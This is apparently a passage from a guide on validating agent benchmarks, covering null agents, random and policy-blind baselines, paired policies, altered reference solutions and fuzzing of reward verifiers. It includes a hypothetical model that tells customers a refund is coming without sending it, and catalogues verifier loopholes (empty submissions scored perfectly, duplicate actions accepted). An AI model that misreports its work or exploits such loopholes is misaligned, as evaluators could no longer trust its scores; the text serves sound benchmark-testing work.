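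Sierra's announcement doesn't give a null-agent score. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that in a recent version of the τ²-bench code, the retail verifier now checks the database and uses a model judge to check statements, while the airline verifier still checks the database and required text. Of the refusal tasks, a null agent would pass only those that require no text. Zhang and colleagues counted unchanged databases in 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks, which suggests that a null agent would pass at most about 16%, provided that every task includes the database check. Running the null agent on a given version of the benchmark would give the actual figure.

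### An empty summary with full marks

A null agent can also pass a task that requires a result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes a run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. The model opened the file, read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary, so its submission was empty. The harness's validity check correctly marked the submission as invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

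The audit measures the effect of such faults by subtracting the score a run deserves from the score it received. Here the difference was 1.00, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. The fault was entirely in the scoring code, which ran the validity check but didn't use the result. The agent hadn't tried to exploit anything. The fix is to score a submission only if it passes the check.

This case came from a group of 105 runs the auditors had flagged as suspicious, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur. But the fault didn't depend on anything Claude had done, and a null agent also submits nothing. If the builders had run a null agent on this task, they would probably have found the problem before testing any model.

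### Repairing the refund desk

At the refund desk, the null agent fails all 60 payment tasks but passes the 40 refusal tasks, so it scores 40%.

Deleting the refusal tasks would bring the null score to zero, but an agent that pays everyone would then get full marks. Requiring a reply would also make the null agent fail, but a script that answers "Sorry, no" to every customer would still pass the refusal tasks. The verifier has to check for evidence that the agent has read the order. If every refusal depends on a date, such as the day the order arrived or the day the customer received an earlier refund, the verifier can require that date in the agent's reply. The customer's message must not mention the date, or a script could copy it from there.

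This repair stops the null agent but not a script that copies the whole order into its reply, since the order contains the right date along with several others. Rejecting replies that contain more than one date would stop that script, but it could also reject a helpful reply saying that the order arrived on March 3 and the refund period ended on April 2. A better solution is to have the agent fill in a short refusal form with a field for the date that rules out the refund. The verifier checks only the form, so the agent can write freely to the customer.

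| Script | Original verifier | Date required in the reply | Date required in the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Null agent** | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **Script that recites the order** | 40% | 40% | 0% |

After this change, the builder has to update the reference solution to fill in the form and run it again on all 100 tasks. If it now fails some of the refusal tasks, the repair has made the verifier too strict. The builder should also test different ways of writing the same date, because a verifier that accepts "March 3" but not "3 March" now rejects correct answers.

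The form ensures only that an agent can't pass a refusal task without the relevant fact. It doesn't show that the agent was polite or that its message to the customer matched what it entered. If an agent that does nothing scores zero, the verifier rejects inaction, but it could still accept work that is half finished or wrong.

### Which floors to repair

Subtracting 40 points from every score is not a substitute for fixing the verifier, because models that behave very differently can get the same score. Suppose two models each pay the right refund in 40 of the 60 payment tasks. On the 40 refusal tasks, the first model correctly explains why no refund is due, while the second tells each customer that the money is on its way but never sends it. The original verifier gives both models 80%, so both would have 40% after the subtraction. If success includes telling the customer the truth, the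 first model succeeded on 80 tasks and the second on 40.

A genuine guessing rate is different. If an agent picks the right option in a multiple-choice question by luck, the verifier is right to accept the answer. No repair to the verifier will help, although the builder can write questions that are harder to guess. The builder can report the guessing rate beside the score, or use a standard correction. If an agent knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*, its expected score is

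*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

With four options, *g* is 25%, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. The formula assumes that the agent either knows the answer or has no idea. An agent that can rule out two of the four options guesses correctly half the time, so the corrected score overstates how much it knows. It's therefore better to publish the raw score and the guessing rate as well as the corrected score.

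The null agent passes some tasks because doing nothing is the right behaviour. For example, an agent that watches a server should leave it alone when nothing is wrong. The builder can pair each of these tasks with a nearly identical one in which a fault occurs, and give credit only to an agent that handles both correctly. The null agent then scores zero on these pairs, and the benchmark still tests whether an agent refrains from acting when no action is needed.

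### Guessing rates

Unlike a null agent, a random policy requires the builder to decide which actions the policy can take, how likely each one is, and how to fill in details such as an order number. These choices affect the result, so the builder should publish them with the number of runs.

For short-answer questions, the average score from random guessing can often be calculated without running an agent. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, a random guess is right with probability 1/*m*. The expected score on a whole benchmark is the average of these probabilities over its questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions have a yes-or-no answer, 30 have four options and 50 ask for a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Random guessing gets an average of 10 + 7.5 + 0.05 = 17.55 questions right, or about 17.6%.

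The rate also depends on how the benchmark counts repeated attempts. Some benchmarks give credit if at least one attempt succeeds, which makes guessing much more effective. Guessing almost never earns credit when every attempt must succeed.

| Type of answer | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes or no** | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| **Four options** | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |
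| **Whole number from 1 to 100** | 1% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |

If some answers are more common than others, a script that always gives the most common one will beat random guessing. When 70% of the yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", a coin flip gets 50% and a script that always answers "yes" gets 70%. The fairer baseline is 70%, since a model can easily learn to favor the most common answer.

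### Why a zero from a random policy is weak evidence

A random policy's chance of success quickly becomes negligible as the number of steps in a task grows. If a task takes six steps and only one of ten choices is right at each step, a random policy succeeds with probability (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs is about 0.1%.

A random policy will almost certainly score zero, but this does not show that the verifier is strict. The wrong states that a verifier might accept are usually close to success, and a random policy hardly ever gets that far.

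Suppose the verifier for the six-step task has a serious fault and never checks the last step. Any agent that gets the first five steps right will then pass, even if it gets the sixth wrong. This raises a random policy's pass rate only from one in a million to one in 100,000, so 1,000 random runs will still almost certainly produce no passes. A competent model might reach the last step in most of its runs, and it would pass even when it got that step wrong.

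A random policy can also miss a fault in a refund verifier, such as one that checks whether the right order received a refund but ignores the amount. To expose this fault, the policy has to choose the refund tool and then the right order. If it takes one action per run, picks each of the two tools half the time and draws at random from 1,000 orders, it does both in one run out of 2,000 on average. After 300 runs on payment tasks, the chance that the fault has shown up at least once is only about 14%.

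Random actions can also hide faults that a null agent would find. On the original refund desk, this random policy would pay a refund in half of its runs, and nearly all of those payments would leave the database in the wrong state, including in the refusal tasks. It would score about 20%. A builder who ran only the random policy might put that score down to luck and miss that an agent can score 40% by doing nothing.

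### What zero acceptances in n runs prove

A series of zeros does set a limit on how often the verifier accepts the random policy. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs of the reference solution, except that *p* is now the chance of acceptance on each run. The chance of no acceptances in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

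(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 runs without an acceptance, the limit is 1%.

If the builder splits the 300 runs evenly across 100 tasks, the 1% limit applies to the average over the benchmark. Each task then has only three runs, and three zeros are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 63%, so the verifier could be badly broken on one task without the average showing it.

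More importantly, the limit holds only for the policy that produced the runs. The random policy in the six-step example could run 300 times without an acceptance, and the builder could correctly report that the verifier accepts fewer than 1% of that policy's runs. But the same verifier would accept every run in which a model got only the last step wrong. More random runs would tighten the limit for the random policy, but they would not show how often the verifier wrongly accepts the model's runs.

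### How ARC-AGI-3 uses random play

Random play is most useful for checking whether tasks are too easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small computer games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Each game has several levels on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has up to five keys, an undo action and a way to select a cell. If pressing keys at random were enough to win, a high score would not show that an agent had worked anything out.

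The builders first let a random player take up to 50,000 steps, to catch games that anyone could win by accident. A longer test of 1,000,000 steps confirmed that random play didn't beat any level after the first. They ran another 1,000,000 steps across all levels, mainly to find crashes, invalid images and other rare defects that ordinary tests might miss. Finding such defects is a good reason to run a random policy even when it is certain never to succeed.

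The builders also calculated the chance of winning more directly. A program tries the available actions from the start of a level and records every distinct state it reaches and the moves between them. It uses this map to calculate how often random play would win, or a limit on that probability if the map is incomplete. The builders' threshold was one win in 10,000 attempts. To show by random play alone that a level met this threshold, they would have needed about 30,000 attempts without a win, by the 3/*n* rule.

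The first level of each game is a deliberate exception. It teaches the player how the game works, and the builders accept that a random player will sometimes win it. In one of the public games, ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts, about 28 times as often as the threshold allows. A lucky win after a long series of random moves adds almost nothing to the score. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for only 1/15 of the score, and a player who needs ten times as many actions as a good human player gets just 1% of the credit for a level.

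These tests concern the difficulty of the games. Each game's rules define winning, and the game engine detects a win directly, so a wrong verdict on a finished level is unlikely. In a refund-desk or programming task, a separate verifier judges the result, and a low score for a random agent leaves most of that verifier's possible mistakes untested.

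## Running agents that ignore the deployment's rules

A model that pays the right refunds may have read the shop's rules or guessed what a typical shop would do. To measure rule-following, a builder needs to know whether an agent can pass without reading the deployment policy, and policy-blind baselines help to find out. Unlike the null agent, these baselines can look up orders, pay refunds and fill in forms, but the policy doesn't affect what they do.

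### Approving or refusing everything

The usual scripts approve every request, refuse every request, or always give the answer key's most common answer. The builder runs each one the same way as the null agent.

Suppose the refund desk's only rule is that the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. In 60 of 100 tasks the order is recent enough, and in the other 40 it is too old. A script that approves every refund scores 60%. A script that refuses every refund scores 40%, because it can copy the delivery date from the order into the refusal form. A model that scores 65% is only five percentage points better than the script that approves every refund.

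Some benchmarks include scripts that follow only part of the rules. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests agents that are allowed to see only some of the relevant evidence. One built-in script answers from what it can see and never mentions the gaps. Another adds a warning, and a more careful one stops when the rules require it and otherwise reports the gap in full. The first script failed badly on all three groups of tasks, so a good answer from the visible evidence was not enough to pass. The paper also claims that the benchmark does not reward trivial refusal, but none of its four scripts refuses every request, so a builder would have to add one to test that claim directly. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) includes constant scripts of this kind and requires them to fail where they should.

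A constant answer is also a useful baseline for a model judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators' verdicts on whether agents in τ²-bench had complied with the deployment policy. The evaluators' weighted agreement with human labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 scored by always answering "compliant". The human annotators agreed with each other on only 65 to 74% of cases, so the low agreement was partly due to the labels.

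### Baselines with an input removed

Researchers were hiding inputs to see whether a task needs them before today's agents existed. In natural language inference, for example, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence. If the task needed both sentences, the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but it clearly beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. On the Stanford dataset (SNLI), it was right 69.0% of the time, against 34.3% for the most common label.

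The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the second sentences often took the same shortcuts. They saw the first sentence and had to invent a second one for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a picture caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, where the contradicting sentence says she is "not" taking money for them. A program can learn to associate such words with contradiction without seeing the caption.

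Embodied question answering had a similar problem. In this task, an agent moves through a simulated house to answer questions such as "What color is the car?" *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested programs that never saw the house. One found the same question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gave its most frequent answer. It was right 48.45% of the time. The agents that explored the house scored between 38.7% and 53.6%, depending on the method and how far from the object they started, and beat the lookup program only when they started close to it. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) also found that models given only the question reached nearly 50%.

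A script that always gave the most common answer scored only 17.15% on the same questions. A builder who had run only that script would have concluded that an agent had to look around the house to answer them. The lookup program did far better because all but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data. A low score for a simple blind script therefore doesn't show that a cleverer blind agent would also score low.

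The refund desk has the same weakness. A script with a hard-coded 30-day window scores 100% without opening the shop's rules. A model trained on many return policies might default to the same number.

### The same request under two deployment policies

In a paired design, the builder presents each request twice, with the same customer, order and tools, and changes only the deployment policy. Any deterministic script that doesn't read the policy will do the same thing both times, so it must get at least one version wrong if the right action differs between them.

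Let *d* be the share of pairs in which the right action differs. It measures one side of deployment dependence, namely how often the correct action changes with the rules. With *N* pairs there are 2*N* tasks. A blind script can at best pass both tasks in the (1 − *d*)*N* pairs where the right action stays the same, and one task in each of the other *dN* pairs. Its best possible score per task is

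(2(1 − *d*)*N* + *dN*) / 2*N* = 1 − *d*/2.

If the benchmark gives credit for a pair only when the agent passes both versions, the limit is 1 − *d*.

Suppose the refund desk runs its 100 requests under a 30-day window and again under a 14-day window. In 30 pairs, the order arrived between 15 and 30 days ago, so the agent should pay under the first policy and refuse under the second. Another 30 orders are recent enough for both windows, and 40 are too old for both. The policies therefore require different actions in 30 of the 100 pairs (*d* = 0.3), and a blind script can score at most 85% per task and 70% per pair. On the 30 differing pairs alone, it can score at most 50% per task and 0% per pair.

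| Blind script | All tasks | All pairs | Tasks in differing pairs | Differing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve everything** | 45% | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| **Refuse everything** | 55% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| **Always use a 30-day window** | 85% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| **Highest possible score** | 85% | 70% | 50% | 0% |

The script that scored 100% on the original desk now reaches the limit for policy-blind scripts. To score higher, a script would have to know which policy applies.

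A script that acts at random has a higher limit on pairs. If it pays with probability *p* in each version, it passes both versions of a differing pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4, so its expected score on all pairs can reach 77.5% rather than 70%. Its expected score per task still can't exceed 85%, although a lucky run can. Using the same random seed for both versions restores the 70% limit, provided that nothing else in the run varies.

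Scores for the two policies should not replace the score per pair, because they don't determine it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if an agent passes a share *a* of the tasks under one policy and *b* under the other, its share of fully passed pairs can lie anywhere between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. For example, *IBBench-Light* (2026) has 144 pairs that test whether a model follows an instruction in one task and treats it as text to process in the other. A Mistral model passed 102 tasks of one kind and 92 of the other. With those totals it could have completed anywhere from 50 to 92 pairs, and it completed 60.

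The same reasoning applies when the rules stay fixed and a fact changes. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* has 60 requests that break an organisation's rules and 60 safe ones with similar actions. The models could not see the facts that separated them. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart should get about 60 of the 120 right, whether it carries out every request or none. The five models carried out 54 to 59 of the forbidden requests and made errors on 2 to 8 of the safe ones. None got more than 64 right, which is not much better than a script that ignores the policy.

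### Choosing the two policies

The limits are tighter when the right action differs in more of the pairs (a larger *d*). If it differs in every pair, a blind script can't pass more than 50% of the tasks or both tasks in any pair. But the builder should keep some pairs in which the right action stays the same. Otherwise an agent could do well by changing its answer whenever the policy's wording changes, even if the change has no bearing on the request.

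At least one of the policies should also require something that an agent would not do by default. *ICLWorld* (2026) tested three models on computer and robot tasks without the rule. They succeeded in only a few computer tasks and no robot tasks, and each success was a coincidence. In one task, the models had to merge conflicting records. A file in the workspace showed when each field had last changed, so all three kept the newer values, which happened to be what the missing rule required. If the rule had been to keep the older values, all three would have failed.

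Models that can read the rules also follow some more readily than others. In the number-sliding game 2048, the models in *ICLWorld* followed rules that match the game's normal aims, such as maximising the score or the merged tiles, more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. Testing an agent on a pair of conventional rules may therefore make its rule-following look better than it is.

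A benchmark that runs the same task under different policies needs a reference solution for each policy, because a new policy can make the task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security policies, replays the original reference solution under its strictest policy. If that solution no longer passes, the builders try to write one that complies. Some tasks have no compliant solution, because the policy forbids an action the task requires. Counting those tasks as agent failures would make the agent look worse at following rules than it is.

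### When a blind script passes both versions

If a blind script scores above the limit, something in the benchmark is wrong. The overall score is a poor way to detect faults, though, because simple scripts usually score far below the limit. Suppose the builder copied the answer key from the 30-day version and forgot to change five answers for the 14-day version. The script that approves everything would score 47.5% instead of 45%, still far below the 85% limit. But it would pass both versions of five differing pairs, when it should pass none. If a deterministic blind script passes both versions of even one differing pair, the benchmark has a fault.

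The fault may be a lenient verifier. For example, it might check the database only in payment tasks and the refusal form only in refusal tasks. A script that both pays the refund and fills in the refusal form would pass both versions. A reference solution would never reveal this, because it doesn't do both.

The answer key may also be wrong, as in the example of the five answers. Sometimes it reflects what the builder meant rather than the written policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes an agent that read a policy strictly and rejected a request that should have gone through. A script that approves everything would have passed. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses whether an airline agent may upgrade a ticket to make a change that would otherwise break the rules. τ³-bench treats this as correct in one task, where the customer asks for it, and as incorrect in another, where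 the customer refuses the upgrade, but the policy doesn't include this distinction. The paper suggests adding a sentence telling the agent not to propose the upgrade unless the customer explicitly requests it.

A script that ignores the policy may also pass because a tool reveals the answer. If the order tool shows a "return by" date that the shop's software calculates from its return window, a script can compare that date with today's and pass every task without reading the policy. Showing the date may be realistic, since real shops have such software. But the benchmark then measures whether an agent can read a date on an order, and the builder should either describe it that way or remove the field.

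Tools can have a similar effect if they enforce the rules themselves. Suppose the refund tool returns an error whenever an order is too old. A script could try to refund every customer and fill in the refusal form whenever it gets an error. It would pass all 200 tasks under both policies, although it would attempt many forbidden refunds.

### Scores that belong to the deployment

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) separates what an agent tries to do from what the deployment lets it do. The agent has a plan with several actions, such as sending a document to a partner. Then new evidence arrives, or someone revokes a permission or tells the agent to stop. At each step, the agent must choose one of eight options for every action, including proceeding, declining and withdrawing it. A simulated safety gate can block actions that the rules forbid.

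Before testing any models, Abouzahra ran three scripts on 30 scenarios. One always proceeded, one always declined, and one had the answer key. The script with the key matched it in all 180 runs, which covered each scenario with three prompts and two gate settings.

| Script | Scenarios with unsafe proposals | Violations, gate off | Violations, gate on | Scenarios with every decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
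| **Always proceed** | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Not reported |
| **Always decline** | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| **Answer key** | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

A count of violations can't distinguish the reckless script from the perfect one when the gate is on. Even with the gate off, it can't distinguish the perfect script from one that refuses to do anything. The benchmark therefore also needs to report unsafe proposals and correct decisions.

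The same thing happened with real models. Abouzahra scored each recorded answer with the gate off and with it on. Under one of the prompts, Llama-3.1-8B made unsafe proposals in 92.7% of the 150 validation scenarios, but the gate reduced its violations to zero, as it did for every model. In a test of whether models leave valid actions alone, Llama wrongly withdrew none of 34. However, it never withdrew anything under the same prompt, so a script that ignored every event would have scored the same.

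A gate can even give a blind script full marks for completing its work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) presents a testbed in which an agent manages a project. The user asks for one step at a time, and the agent carries out a step by "booking" it. It must not book steps the user has cancelled, steps waiting for other work, or finished steps the user has not ordered it to repeat. One wrong booking fails the episode.

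A script that booked every request, with no memory of earlier ones, scored 1.00 behind a gate with access to the exact state of the project. It scored 0.99 when the gate used a plan a language model had extracted from the instructions. Without the gate, the script would fail every episode, because every episode includes requests for steps that are not yet allowed.

| Agent, on projects with ten steps | No help | Instruction at each request | Instruction and gate |
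|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-35B** | 25% | 68% | 98% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| **Script that books every request** | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Both models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The script ignores the instructions, so they make no difference to its score. The larger model did better on its own and when given an instruction about whether each step was allowed, but the gate removed the difference between the models. A score of 98% behind this gate is evidence that the gate works, but little evidence of whether the model follows rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han reach the same conclusion about their gate. They also placed a perfect scripted agent behind a deliberately corrupted version of the software that tracks the project. The agent failed all 15 episodes, which shows that a faulty deployment can ruin a good agent's score.

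The size of the effect depends on the model. When the same researchers added a gate to τ²-bench's airline tasks, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but Qwen3.6-35B's did not change because that model rarely attempted the actions the gate blocks. A fixed deduction for the gate would therefore be unfair to one of them. On another benchmark, where the gate had to judge whether a message called for an action, it blocked correct actions and lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%.

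*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a gate blocked at least one action in 68 of 600 τ²-bench airline runs, and that 52 of those 68 runs still succeeded. The gate may have prevented up to 52 failures, or about 9% of all runs. The true number is probably lower, because the verifier might have accepted some of the blocked actions.

It makes sense to run the blind scripts in exactly the same deployment as the models, with every gate and tool check on, and then again with as many of them off as possible. The difference between a script's two scores measures how much the setup affects its score. If a blind script does well only with the gate on, the builder can report the model's result as a score for the whole system. Assessing the model itself also requires the harness to record the actions that the gate blocked.

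### Taking the rules away from a real model

A policy-blind script's low score shows that the correct answers depend on the rules, but not that a high-scoring model used them. If the benchmark uses only the 30-day policy, a model can score 100% by guessing the window. To find out what a model relies on, the builder has to test it under different rules.

Yao and colleagues did this in 2024 by removing the deployment policy from the prompts of two models on τ-bench.

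| Model | Shop, with policy | Shop, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

In the shop, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points without the policy, or about five of the 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues conclude that most of its successes there came from common sense and an intuitive use of the tools. The airline's rules are more complicated and less predictable, and GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its score without them. GPT-3.5 lost almost nothing there, probably because it couldn't apply the rules even when it had them. GPT-4o without the airline policy also scored far below the 38% that Zhu and colleagues later measured for an agent that does nothing, presumably because it made many changes that the rules forbid.

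Removing τ-bench's policy document doesn't test the effect of the rules alone, because the document also explains the database and the procedures. Experiments that remove images have the same problem. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) ran models on questions about videos without the videos, and their scores on the multiple-choice tasks fell to about the level of guessing. But the test also removed information that the researchers had derived from the videos, and the paper warns that it therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the images themselves.

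Removing a single rule gives a cleaner comparison. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested their project instructions with and without the sentence telling the agent to perform each step only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro, using step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without the sentence and in all 32 with it. The episodes were otherwise the same, so the sentence probably caused the improvement.

Replacing the deciding information with wrong information is even more revealing. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models short problems with six possible actions. One field in the prompt determined the right action, and Jia removed it or replaced it with the field from another problem. In the strictest removal test, Qwen2.5-32B chose the right action 99.8% of the time with the field and 3.7% without it.

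In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max, both models were always right when they saw the full problem or only the deciding field. When they were told only how common each action was, they were right at most 20.8% of the time. With a field from the wrong problem, GPT-5.4-mini was right in 0.8% of cases and Qwen3-max in 1.7%. This is worse than guessing because the models often followed the wrong field. GPT-5.4-mini chose the action that field indicated in 95.8% of cases, so it was not ignoring the field.

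These problems are much simpler than applying a refund policy, because the action was almost explicit in the deciding field. A shop's rules may have exceptions that an agent has to find and combine with facts from the database. Jia limits the claim to such short, fixed-choice problems. The method still works for the refund desk, where the builder can swap one shop's rules for the other's and look at the 30 orders that arrived between 15 and 30 days ago.

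| Rules in the prompt | Model that uses the rules | Model that assumes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **30-day window** | Pays | Pays |
| **No rules** | Depends on its own default | Pays |
| **14-day window** | Refuses | Pays |

Removing the rules may not separate the two models, since a model that normally reads the rules might also assume 30 days without them. Swapping the rules always separates the models. The builder should repeat the swap with other clauses, such as an exception for damaged goods, because a model that notices the number of days may still overlook the exception.

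## Testing the verifier with near-miss solutions and planted defects

Most of the scripts described so far complete a task perfectly, do nothing, or make the same crude mistake every time. A model is more likely to do nearly everything right but, for example, pay the same refund twice. A builder can test how the verifier handles such runs by altering a correct solution, and can also check that scripts of different skill get different scores. The builder can then plant defects in the verifier to see whether these tests detect them.

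### Altering a correct solution

The builder copies the reference solution, changes one thing and works out the right verdict before running the changed copy. The verifier should accept the copy if the change is harmless and reject it if the change is damaging.

Suppose a customer at the refund desk has two orders and is due $80 on one of them. The original verifier rejects a correct refund paid in two instalments. To fix this, the builder might require only that refunds on the right order total at least $80. A more careful fix would require refunds of exactly $80 in total on that order and none on any other.

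| Change to the reference solution | Right verdict | Original verifier | "At least $80" | "Exactly $80, no others" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Words the reply differently** | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Replies before paying** | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Pays in two instalments** | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Accept | Accept |
| **Pays $70** | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
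| **Pays $80 on the other order** | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Pays the $80 twice** | Reject | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject |

The "at least $80" repair removes a false rejection but introduces a false acceptance, because $160 also passes. Neither the reference solution nor the null agent would reveal this, so the builder should rerun the whole set of altered solutions after every change to the verifier. For the refusal tasks, the set could include a form that uses the wrong date from the same order, which the verifier should reject.

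Published benchmarks have had the same fault. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, altered correct runs on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and on WorkArena, where they fill in business forms in a browser. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich's script sent the last one twice, and the verifier accepted the run because it matches requests to the expected shares by recipient but doesn't count them.

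The verifiers were much better at rejecting runs with missing or incorrect work. They rejected all 168 such runs on AppWorld and 84 of 93 on WorkArena. The other nine were actually correct, because the field that the script skipped already contained the right value. All the confirmed false acceptances, six on AppWorld and 36 on WorkArena, were runs that did the requested work but also changed something else. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts don't show how common each kind of fault is. But models do make unrequested changes, and in AppWorld's own test runs, 29 failed attempts had sent the same payment request twice.

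Adding one line of code per task type to count the new records fixed the AppWorld fault. The corrected verifier rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. It also accepted all 13 earlier model runs on these tasks that the original verifier had accepted.

An altered script may not do the damage its author intended. Abrich repeated the last action in 48 AppWorld tasks, and the verifier accepted 39 of these runs. In 33 of them, the repeated action had added nothing to the database, so there may have been nothing to reject. If the refund tool blocks a second refund on the same order, the script that tries to refund the order twice also ends with the correct database. The builder has to check the final state separately to confirm the damage before calling an acceptance false.

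### Choosing the alterations

A good set of test solutions would expose a crude verifier. Yin and colleagues check their set against a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. A set can't detect the third if the reference is its only correct solution, however many wrong ones it includes. Their 222 tasks have 1,344 harmless variants of the reference solutions, along with 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 deliberate attacks on the verifier.

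The harmless variants were especially useful for testing verifiers written by language models. For all 19 models, the verifiers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. In one banking task, a verifier's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, at least 87.9% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they were given, a fault that testing each verifier on a single correct solution would have exposed.

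The damaging changes need to be subtle. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected obvious changes, so its builders tried harder ones, such as changing a single deeply nested value or shifting all the numbers together. In an audit, the verifier accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones. All six of those correct outputs described the right surface but divided it into a different pattern of small faces.

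Some alterations should introduce a mistake that is consistent throughout the run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) builds tasks that span several applications. Of its 135 accepted final verifiers, 76 referred only to values from the run. At the refund desk, such a verifier might check that the sum in the database matches the sum in the agent's message, so it would accept a run in which both showed the same wrong sum. The builders replaced the values from the run with known correct ones, then altered individual values to test the verifiers. The final verifiers caught 823 alterations and other checks caught many more, but 5,929 went undetected. Some of these may have been harmless, since a run can contain values that don't affect the outcome.

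### Generating wrong answers in bulk

Writing each alteration by hand limits how many a builder can test. Fuzzing, a software-testing method, instead runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to verifiers that reward models during training. A flaw in such a verifier can do lasting harm, because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

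Ray wrote deliberately flawed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. A generator then altered answers in known ways. An arithmetic answer might mention the right number before giving a wrong result, a tool call might have all the required fields but the wrong values, and a program might print the expected output instead of returning it.

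| Type of answer | Wrong answers per round | Flawed verifier accepted | Strict verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| **Tool calls** | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| **Programs** | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

The percentages are averages over ten rounds. They are high because Ray planted the flaws and aimed the answers at them, so they don't estimate how often verifiers in use make mistakes. A verifier that rejected everything would also have produced the zeros, because the sets of tool calls and programs contained no correct answers.

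Adding checks one at a time showed which ones reduced false acceptances. When the tool-call verifier checked only that the required fields were present, it accepted 437 of the 500 wrong answers. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the values reduced it to 187. The number reached zero only after the verifier also rejected extra fields, repeated fields and any text around the call. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the 28, but comparing the numbers more precisely removed them all.

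Ray also tested three verifiers based on open-source software. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All 10 contained the right number in running text but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them is a fault only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter verifier built on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify.

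The third, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them, so the test doesn't show whether its checks work. A builder should count unreadable answers separately from those the verifier reads and rejects.

### Ranking scripts of known skill

Altered solutions test individual verdicts. To test the benchmark's overall score, the builder can write several scripts that differ in skill and confirm that the better ones score higher.

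Suppose the refund shop deducts return postage, and this affects 20 of the 60 payment tasks. A script that follows every other rule but forgets the postage should score 80%. If it scores 100%, the same as the reference solution, the verifier isn't checking the amount. One script is certain to rank above another only if it succeeds on every task the other does and on some more. A script that handles postage but not dates could reasonably score above or below one that handles dates but not postage.

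Scripts can also test the scoring at both ends of the scale. *World Agent* (2026), which tests whether language models can keep a simulated world running, has one script that takes its predictions from the simulator and should score 1. Another predicts that nothing will change and should score 0 whenever something changes. These results check the scoring code, but as the paper points out, agreement with the simulator doesn't prove that the simulator follows the intended rules.

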